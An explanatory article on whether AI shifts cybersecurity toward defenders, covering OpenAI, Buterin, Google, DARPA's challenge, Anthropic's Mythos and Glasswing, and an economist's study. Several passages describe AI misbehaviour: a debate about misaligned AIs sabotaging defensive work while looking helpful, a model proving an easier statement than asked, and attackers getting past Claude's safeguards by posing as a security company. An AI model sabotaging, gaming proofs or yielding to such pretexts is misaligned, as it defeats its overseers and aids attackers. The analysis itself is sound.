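# AI labs and defensive-acceleration advocates on whether AI will favor cyber defenders

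## The first claims that AI would help defenders most, 2023 to 2024

Since 2023, several AI companies and a loose movement that favors "defensive acceleration" have argued that advanced AI can shift the advantage in cybersecurity from attackers to defenders, provided that defenders get it early and use it widely. The argument developed in three texts: OpenAI's June 2023 announcement of a grant program; Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay on which technologies to speed up; and Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), a white paper for policymakers.

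### How a flaw becomes a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Suppose a researcher finds that a common office router obeys a certain malformed message without requiring a password. She tells the manufacturer, which publishes a patch two weeks later. But someone at a dentist's office turned off automatic updates after an inconvenient restart, and nobody there installs the patch until spring. Until then, anyone who has read about the flaw can use it against the office. Google describes the same pattern among real users, who turn off automatic updates and lose control of a device, which the attacker then uses to reach others.

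If an attacker had found the router's flaw first and kept it secret, the flaw would have been a "zero-day", a vulnerability the maker doesn't know about.

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack computer systems successfully compared with protecting them. Many security professionals think it favors attackers, usually because of the defender's dilemma, which holds that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is an exaggeration, because an intruder who gets past one barrier usually has to get past several more unnoticed, which gives defenders more chances to stop the attack. Google, whose paper is about the dilemma, calls the popular versions of it "poorly constructed and often over-simplified".

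### OpenAI's grants and the argument from coordination

The stated aim of OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program was that advanced AI should "benefit defenders first and most". The program had a fund of $1 million, a thousandth of the sum the company would attach to defensive work in 2026. OpenAI offered the money in increments of $10,000, as cash, credits for using its models, or an equivalent. It would not consider offensive projects "at this time", and it preferred practical tools whose makers would share them widely. The suggested projects included sorting security alerts, finding flaws in source code, and patching those flaws automatically.

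OpenAI granted that attackers work under fewer constraints, but argued in a single sentence that defenders have something more valuable, which is coordination towards a common goal. The argument has some merit. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw can protect every customer with one patch, whereas an attacker who shares a zero-day soon makes it useless. Yet attackers also cooperate, and small organizations such as dentists' offices don't coordinate with anyone. The larger problem is that the argument is barely about AI. If attackers can use the same models, coordination has to make those models more useful to defenders than to attackers, and OpenAI did not explain how it would.

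Earlier theory had already suggested that equal access does not always favor the same side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built simple models of conflicts in which both sides keep increasing their investment. In their model of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, these increases favor offense when investment is low and defense when it is high.

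In a simplified example, a program has one flaw, and an attacker and a defender search for it independently with the same tool, each finding it with probability *p*. The attacker gets in only if he finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). That probability is 9 percent with a weak tool (*p* = 0.1), 25 percent with a better one (*p* = 0.5), and 9 percent again with an excellent one (*p* = 0.9). An AI model that everyone can use may therefore hurt defenders before it helps them. The example also favors defenders, since it assumes they patch the flaw everywhere on the day they find it.

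A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described eight of the projects it had supported. Boston University researchers were trying to improve language models' ability to find and fix vulnerabilities. A group at Santa Cruz was designing agents that respond to network intruders on their own. MIT researchers were automating "red-teaming", in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, so defensive work was already hard to separate from offensive work. Three of the eight projects, at Berkeley, Dartmouth and the company Mithril Security, aimed to protect AI systems or the data people send to them, which is different from using AI to protect other systems. Measuring the security abilities of AI had been one of the program's three aims, but the follow-up contained no measured results.

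### Buterin's case for favoring defense

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, approached the subject through political philosophy. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of this enthusiasm, but he argued that the direction of technology matters as much as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. He named his alternative "d/acc" after "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), the movement to speed up technology in general.

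The *d* stands mainly for defense, which means building things that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. It also stands for "differential", decentralization and democracy. "Differential" means choosing what to promote and what to discourage, an idea Buterin took from effective-altruist writing on "differential technology development". Decentralization means that the protection should not depend on a powerful authority. Democracy is partly the political result he hopes for and partly a set of tools that help large groups decide things together.

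In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin lists cyber defense as one of four fields, alongside physical defense, protection against disease, and "info defense" against scams and falsehoods. It differs from info defense in that reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. His examples include secure chips inside phones, browsers that keep applications away from the rest of a computer's files, replacements for passwords, and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens of a country without revealing which citizen they are. AI is not among these examples, and although Buterin argues for making defense easier, he leaves open whether AI will do so. He went further in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, where he suggested that very capable bug-finding AI could eventually lead to software without bugs, an argument he later developed at length.

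Buterin thinks easy defense helps keep power decentralized as well as keeping people safe. He argues that Switzerland could hand power down to its cantons partly because mountains protected it, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. Where attack is easy, he reasons, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge. These cases are hand-picked, and Switzerland differs from the steppe in many ways besides terrain. The email example in *My techno-optimism* is stronger evidence for computing. Email was poorly secured against spam, and the fight against spam unintentionally left it in the hands of a few large providers, because a newcomer's server struggles to win trust.

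Two days after the essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) published a friendly critique, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. It objected that most technologies are "in some sense dual use", so sorting them into offensive and defensive is surprisingly hard. Nuclear powers, for example, describe their weapons as defensive. Buterin's essay had already conceded that some technologies fall on both sides, and argued that "freedom" has blurred edges too but is still worth pursuing. That answer is fair for air filters and vaccines but weaker for cybersecurity, where the central tool, a program that finds flaws, can serve both attackers and defenders.

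Nielsen also pointed out that safety and security are public goods, which markets undersupply, and asked how the market ought to change. Buterin addressed this more fully in January 2025, when he restated his position in *d/acc* (2025). He proposed new ways of funding public goods and raised the idea of making people legally liable if an AI hacks equipment they own or operate and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give every data center operator a financial reason to secure its equipment. As he worded it, the liability would also apply to small businesses, such as a dentist's office with an old router.

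Critics argued that if AI with general human ability was three years away, defenses would come too late, and somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and accepted much of it. He favored liability first and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He described both as stopgaps while defenders build.

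The restatement also sets Buterin apart from people who want AI to run defenses by itself. For now, *d/acc* recommends building "AI-as-tools rather than AI-as-highly-autonomous-agents", and it favors liability for users partly because this would push developers towards systems that follow a person's intentions closely. Buterin does not object to automation itself, and in 2023 he praised a cryptocurrency wallet that automatically blocks known scam sites. But blocking sites on a list is a much narrower task than reconfiguring a company's network, which an autonomous agent would do on its own judgment.

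### Google's plan to reverse the dilemma

Google published its white paper on 16 February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference. In the accompanying announcement, *How AI can strengthen digital security*, Google security executives Venables and Hansen (2024) also promised $2 million in research grants and partnerships and released a free tool that identifies file types, a step in detecting malicious software.

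Google's is the only one of the three texts that explains in any detail why AI should help defenders more. Google writes that millions of organizations hold something worth stealing, but most of them have no IT staff. Large companies have staff, but they get more alerts than they can handle. And an attacker who discovers a zero-day can use it in secret for years. Google expects AI to supply the missing expertise, sort the alerts, and find flaws while programmers are still writing the code, before attackers can examine it.

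Google's main argument is about expertise. It reasons that every attacker already has some skill, while many defenders have none, so a technology that makes everyone competent helps defenders more. The paper cites early studies in which inexperienced workers gained the most from AI. But the same finding applies to inexperienced criminals, and Google says elsewhere in the paper that AI could significantly strengthen attackers "with limited resources and capabilities". Google's comparison also leaves out people who could not attack before but may start if AI lowers the skill required for a break-in.

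In the paper, Google also describes a longer-term goal, a "digital immune system" in which AI would continuously watch what attackers do, look for weaknesses they might use, write and test patches, install them and monitor the result. This would address the dentist's problem because patching would no longer depend on someone remembering to do it. Google acknowledges that complete self-healing networks "are not a reality" and will take a long time to achieve.

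Google's policy requests follow from its plan, and they also suit a company that sells AI security products. Google asked governments to let developers keep training models on public data, to release government security data, and to speed up purchases of AI defenses by public bodies and critical infrastructure. It opposed any rule that would let users opt out of AI security functions, arguing that one compromised user endangers others on the network.

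Autonomous defense means AI that changes or blocks something on a live system without a person approving the action. Google wrote in the paper that autonomous capabilities for defense "will be mandatory in the future", though elsewhere it limited the move from assisting people to acting alone to "select cases", eventually. It wanted the systems to be auditable, with human operators able "to redirect or stop the system if needed", but said that requirements for a human in the loop "should be risk-based". Google wanted people to be able to intervene but resisted a general rule that they approve each action beforehand. It did not say which actions are risky enough to need approval, although deciding that is most of the practical difficulty.

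### Speed, access and autonomy

OpenAI, Google and Buterin all wanted defenders to get AI quickly, though only Buterin was also ready to slow anything else down. They differed more on whether defenders should get it before others. OpenAI used the word "first", but its program had no way to give defenders earlier access. The credits paid for use of the company's models, and the free accounts it gave security workers were for ChatGPT Plus, which was already on sale to the public. Google went further and wanted defenders to have better models than attackers, through pooled security data that criminals cannot match, controls on computing power, and sanctions against hostile states. Buterin's principles weigh against such priority, because he wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", which fits poorly with a company or government deciding who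 counts as a defender.

Google, Buterin and OpenAI differed most on autonomous AI. Google expected to need it, Buterin distrusted it, and OpenAI funded research on it without taking a position on who should approve which actions.

For evidence, OpenAI offered an aspiration and Buterin offered historical analogies. Google offered numbers, all from its own products and teams. Its Gemini model fixed 15 percent of the bugs found by one class of testing tools, resulting in hundreds of patches. Its incident analysts saved 51 percent of their time when they used generative AI in their write-ups, and AI detected malicious scripts up to 70 percent better than traditional methods alone. These are real gains for defenders, if the company measured them well. About attackers, Google could report only that their use of AI in break-ins was still limited and mostly served to deceive people. That described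 early 2024, when the models were weak, and gave little idea of what attackers would do with strong ones.

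## The argument that defenders win in the end, and the tests of 2025

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Buterin returned to the idea of bug-free software, which he had raised on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one of two endings, exterminates humanity in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He claimed that the cybersecurity "endgame" is "very defense-favoring".

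### Finding the flaws before release

The argument depends on when the search for flaws happens. Developers already run automatic checks whenever someone changes a program's code, a practice called continuous integration. If a very good AI bug-finder became one of those checks, the maker of the office router would run it on each new version and fix whatever it found before selling the router, so no customer would have to install a patch. An attacker who later ran the same tool would find nothing left to use, because the developer had used it first, on code nobody else had seen.

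Buterin accepts that in the short term an attacker with sole access to a superb bug-finder would find many bugs. His argument therefore depends on such tools being "available out in the open". He adds that, if he is right, opposing open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, becomes riskier, because defense fails when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

He also names two kinds of bug that would survive. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and nobody had fully worked out what people wanted from the code. Others would remain where security isn't critical, because companies will probably use the gains from AI to add features or cut budgets instead. Buterin thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. The second may still cover many systems, including office routers that give attackers a way into other systems.

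Buterin's evidence for the trend was thin. It was a chart of bugs per thousand lines of code under the best security practices, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, and he acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most experts in the field. Aspen Digital, a technology policy program, later reported wider signs that defenders may be gaining, especially in software security. Buterin's better argument was that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not produce code without such bugs, superintelligence would be much weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. That is a good reply to the scenario, but companies can learn little from it about the years before superintelligence.

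Defenders also need the AI that searches for flaws to be honest. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in his scenario the strongest AIs all have goals their makers did not intend and have used their lead to shut out rivals. Those same AIs would then build the defensive technology, and would sabotage whatever threatened their plans. The researcher Tom Davidson answered that they might get caught. A company could ask human experts for their own list of the fifty most promising defenses, treat a great idea the AI had missed as evidence of sabotage, and train the AI against it. Kokotajlo thought an AI could run plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and that employees would never agree on what the omission meant. But he accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

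Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted more generally that defenses come in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

Bug-finding is an easier case than most for Davidson's side. A company can plant flaws and see whether the AI reports them, or run a rival's tool on the same code. It can also ask for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can check no matter who wrote it.

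### Proofs and what they leave out

Buterin argued for such proofs in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, published in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. In formal verification, a programmer writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. For the router, the specification might be that no message changes a setting unless the sender has given the password. The proof covers every possible message, while testers can try a million and still miss the malformed one that works.

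Machine-checkable proofs have existed for nearly sixty years, but few programmers used them because they are tedious to write. Buterin argues that AI can now write them. A person can leave a model running for hours, and the checker will reject any false step, so the person only has to read the final statement and decide whether it is the right one. That check is necessary because a model can substitute an easier statement for the one it was supposed to prove, as one of Buterin's own models once did.

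The method works best when a program's purpose is much simpler than its workings, as with encryption. Even there, a specification can be wrong or incomplete. Buterin imagines ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's core software that all contain the same fatal flaw. He also describes a real cryptographic library whose developers had not proved that it handled bad input safely, and a malformed message could crash the program.

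Verified software can also fail because of something the proof doesn't cover. The company Cryspen's verified cryptographic software produced different keys on different machines from the same input because of a faulty routine outside the proof. CompCert, a verified program that translates source code into machine instructions, sometimes produced invalid instructions because its model of the chip left out a size limit. A proof about code also doesn't stop someone nearby from working out a secret key by measuring the chip's power use. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes how unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a memory error in the unverified software underneath it.

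By 2026 Buterin had settled on a narrower claim than bug-free software. He expects AI to produce a lot of hasty code and the total number of bugs to rise. But he thinks software will split into a "secure core", which developers verify and keep small, and a much larger edge that runs with the fewest permissions it needs, so that a break-in at the edge would not reach the core. This is easier to believe, but it is mostly a plan for software that developers have yet to write, and a verified design for new routers would not protect the ones already installed.

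### How many flaws stay open

A simple model shows how much depends on old equipment of that kind. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are not estimates. A system has 100 flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find a share *d*. Of the flaws that defenders find, they fix a share *f* in time, meaning that the patch is on users' machines before an attacker can use the flaw. Each flaw the attackers know about is therefore closed with probability *f*·*d*, and the number still exposed is

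100 · *a* · (1 − *f*·*d*).

If both sides use the same AI and are equally skilled with it, *a* and *d* rise together:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Exposed if defenders fix every find in time (*f* = 1) | Exposed if they fix half in time (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

When defenders fix everything they find, exposure rises and then falls, as in the earlier example with a single flaw. The formula for this case is the same one Garfinkel and Dafoe derived for undiscovered flaws, because in their basic model a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. But if defenders fix only half of their finds in time, exposure keeps rising and approaches 50. Exposure peaks when each side finds a share 1/(2*f*) of the flaws, where *f* is the share of their finds that defenders fix in time, so it never falls if *f* is 0.5 or lower.

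Reaching the turning point isn't enough to leave defenders better off, either. With perfect tools on both sides, 100·(1 − *f*) flaws stay exposed, where *f* is the share of their finds that defenders fix in time. Defenders who started at 10 percent skill end up better off only if that share is more than about 91 percent.

Buterin's endgame amounts to a claim about *f*. A developer who finds a flaw before release fixes it for every customer at once, so *f* is 1. For software already in use, *f* depends on busy people installing the patches. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had reached a similar conclusion from models fitted to historical delays. About 80 percent of vulnerabilities have a patch ready on the day they become public, so writing patches faster would help only a little. Installing them five times as fast would lower the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by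 about a quarter.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) cite a UK government finding that only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The finding suggests that *f* is low for the companies they call "trailing-edge organizations", but it doesn't measure *f* directly, because policy differs from practice and two weeks may or may not be fast enough. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let attackers build exploits sooner, which would lower *f* even if companies patched as fast as before. They argue that many of these companies have been safe so far only because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. That protection weakens as AI lets attackers carry out each additional attack with fewer resources.

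The assumption that the two sides search independently probably makes the model too pessimistic. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and thought automated tools' findings might overlap more than people's. The overlap among people seems to have been small. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives an older estimate, by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, of 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. If everyone used the same AI, the figure could be far higher. But overlap can't make up for slow patching. If both sides find exactly the same 90 flaws and defenders fix half of them in time, attackers can still use 45, hardly fewer than the 49.5 in the table.

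The model also fixes the number of flaws at 100, although programmers constantly add new ones. CSET's work suggests that tools that only search faster help defenders, who can find all the flaws early, perhaps before release. It also suggests that more creative tools may do more harm than good, because they keep finding flaws that nobody would have found before.

### What AI could find and fix in 2025

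Several tests in 2025 measured parts of this argument, using models that their developers have since replaced. The largest was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the August 2025 final. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that an AI could not answer from memory. A patch earned up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Both were worth less the later they were submitted.

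Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. The language model wrote inputs that a fuzzer was unlikely to produce on its own, and the fuzzer then tried many variations. Trail of Bits, a small company that came second, avoided the most advanced reasoning models and broke the work into small steps for cheaper ones. This is some evidence that defenders can do a lot without the strongest model.

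DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports, in a corrected count, that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, CyberScoop reported, and the teams patched none of the six flaws in C programs.

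These numbers are impressive for defense, but they combine the results of seven systems, and no single defender would have matched them. The contest had no attackers, and its scoring did not cover installing the patches. DARPA also arranged for all seven systems to become open source, which meets Buterin's condition that the tools be openly available but also gives attackers the part of each system that finds flaws.

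Google had already produced a small example of the endgame outside a competition. Its Big Sleep team used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the bug was fixed before the code was released. Murphy and Stone, however, cite the case as an example of what a few leading companies can do and most others can't.

In October 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Building AI for cyber defenders*. The company had trained the model to find and patch flaws, and had avoided work that clearly favored offense, such as writing malicious software. In one test, CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw in a real program from a rough description. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 28.9 percent of tasks with a limit of $2 per task. With 30 tries per task, costing about $45, it succeeded in 66.7 percent. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5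 percent of programs with one try and in more than 33 percent with 30.

It was therefore cheap to keep trying, for attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic remarked that real attackers rarely stop at $2. Criminals also reproduce flaws from the descriptions in security announcements, so the same skill that helps defenders confirm a flaw leaves them less time to install the patch.

Sonnet 4.5 looked much worse at patching. Only 15 percent of its patches counted as equivalent to the ones human programmers had written. This figure understates how many patches worked, because Anthropic had Claude compare each patch with the human one, and a flaw often has several correct fixes. If a program crashes on an overlong message, one programmer might reject the message and another might make room for it. Both fixes remove the flaw, but a grader comparing the second only with the first may mark it as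 wrong. Anthropic checked some of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found that they worked identically to the human ones, which supports 15 percent as a minimum but doesn't show how many of the other 85 percent worked.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attacking and defending AI agents against each other in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had two agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one for attack and one for defense. Across the 46 team results, the defending agent patched at least one flaw 54.3 percent of the time, and the attacking agent broke in 28.3 percent of the time. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.019).

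The advantage vanished once defenders also had to keep their services running. Only 23.9 percent of teams both patched a flaw and kept everything available, because the defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Only 15.2 percent did both and also had no intruder. Neither figure differs significantly from the 28.3 percent break-in rate. However, 46 results are too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe. For the 23.9 percent figure, the confidence interval for the gap between the two sides runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

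The conditions were artificial in other ways. Defenders began with full control of their machine, while attackers had only its address and 15 minutes. A real intruder can take months. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The lead authors' company, Alias Robotics, also makes the software that ran them. Still, the broken services are a warning about autonomous defense, because a patch that fixes a vulnerability may not help a business if it also takes down the booking system. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the defender's need for reliability among the attacker's advantages.

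Real attackers were using the same models by then. In October Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to build a large extortion scheme that would once have needed a team. In November it disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had directed Claude against about thirty organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available tools, so they gained labor from AI, and Murphy and Stone had identified labor as the main limit on attacks.

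Claude also made mistakes in the campaign, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Such an error delayed the attackers a little, whereas a defending agent's error could take down the service it was protecting. The group had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defenses.

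## Giving defenders the strongest models first, January to June 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and many other programs reuse. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search at Anthropic and confirmed the vulnerabilities, urged defenders to secure as much code as possible "while the window exists". Two months later, the company based a release policy on the same idea. The policy, defenders-first access, gives vetted defenders a capable AI model before the public can use it.

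Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with ordinary programming tools and no special instructions. They focused on memory errors because these often crash a program, and a crash is easy to confirm. Some of the projects had already been through years of fuzzing. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then read the record of past changes, noticed a security fix, and looked for other places that still needed the same fix. Anthropic's researchers checked the first findings and wrote the patches by hand, but there were soon so many findings that they had to bring in outside experts.

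### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at this work, and the company decided not to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model defensively, on their own systems and on open-source code.

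Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Most of the money therefore paid for finding flaws, and some of it went to the world's richest companies. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, independently judged the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated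 attack on a corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

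Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

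### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI had started its own program on the day Opus 4.6 came out. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it explained that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a careful programmer or an attacker, so its models refused some legitimate work. Under the new program, the models would refuse fewer requests from people who verified their identity. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive projects, ten times the total of its 2023 fund.

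A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, also in a limited preview.

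OpenAI made the case for this approach in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April. It argued that criminals can already do harm with mid-range models, so restricting the best ones to a very small group mostly holds back defenders. It proposed "controlled acceleration", which would give more people access but apply stricter vetting and monitoring to more capable models. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities, which can't run such models themselves, would benefit through security contractors and government programs.

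OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how fast to widen access. OpenAI also limited its most permissive models to people it had vetted, and it wrote the criteria, so it still decided who counted as a defender. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Wider access protects more people but gives impostors more chances to get in, and the spies who used Claude in 2025 had posed as a security company. Neither company published evidence on how often its vetting failed.

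### What changed at the companies with access

The partners' own reports can't show how many flaws they would have found without Mythos. To estimate this, Mosk (2026), an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public vulnerability records in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* He compared 13 companies (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that had been barred from Anthropic's models since September 2025 because of their owners' nationality. This difference-in-differences method compares how much each group changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. Adding Russian firms didn't change the results, because the nine in the sample had published only ten vulnerabilities between them.

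The companies with access published about 120 percent more vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per company each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150 percent. The increase was not limited to easy crashes, since it also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

Chinese firms are a questionable comparison. They are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Constant differences would not bias the result, but a change in April 2026 would. Mosk found no sign of one. Chinese disclosures rose slightly after the launch, and the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. Mosk also found no effect when testing an imaginary launch date a year earlier. Public data can't rule out that China began withholding some flaws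 entirely.

A harder problem is that Chinese firms lacked even Anthropic's public models. Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and the increase linked to Mythos fell to about 63 percent. This estimate may be too low because some partners were already using Mythos in March.

Mosk's second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, stopped in May, before Anthropic admitted more organizations. The increase was only about 40 percent, and the evidence for it was weaker. Timing explains part of the difference, because the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. The comparison group also includes a Mythos user, Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs with the model by May, according to Anthropic. Yet the public records contain no Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April or May, so they can miss much of what a company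 finds in its own systems.

| Change at companies with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities published | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
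| Number exploited within three months | too few Chinese cases to compare | no significant change |

The falling share of exploited flaws may not mean that defenders are doing better, because the share also falls when companies publish more flaws. If companies publish 100 flaws and attackers exploit 6, the share is 6 percent. If a better model helps the companies publish 250 and attackers exploit the same 6, the share drops to 2.4 percent with no fewer attacks. Mosk thinks this kind of dilution explains the result, and calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Both before and after the launch, the companies published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers were already exploiting or went on to exploit within three months.

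The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because every announcement of a flaw also informs attackers. If the extra 150 flaws in the example had been as useful to them as the first 100, they would have exploited 15. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. Any reduction might also come later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer before Glasswing began. The attackers in this study did not have Mythos, so the study measures the value of a head start and gives little idea of what happens once both sides have the same model.

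Mosk also studied outside researchers, who search other companies' code for flaws and collect rewards called bug bounties. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, which benefited as a result. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. The decline also applies only to researchers already active in 2024, and total outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled because so many newcomers arrived.

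### Finding flaws and fixing them

The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that finding more flaws would help soon. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), he observed that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one, and that many systems either can't be patched or don't get patched. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details.

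Some of the secrecy is ordinary practice. Researchers usually give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw, and Anthropic was still early in that period. It had also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let outsiders check later that it had them when it said it did. But Anthropic admitted that the low number of patches also reflected "a genuine problem", because it was adding work to an overloaded system.

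The evidence for large companies is better than Schneier feared. Mosk found that the Glasswing companies fixed flaws reported by an outside program as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributors, who pass fixes on to users, still took a median of one day. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and announced. The study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, while the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, so the figures could be missing a large backlog.

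In getting flaws patched, who owns the code seems to matter more than which model found the flaw. Anthropic reported that corporate customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, whereas an open-source project often depends on a few volunteers who must first check whether a stranger's report is correct.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan discussed unpatched systems in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Phones, browsers and major internet services update quickly, but cars, thermostats and industrial machines may never get a fix. Under the exposure model, if nobody patches that equipment, better tools only expose more of its flaws. Schneier and Raghavan would put such machines behind strict, constantly updated firewalls. This works for a factory with a security team, but a dentist's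 office may have no firewall other than its router.

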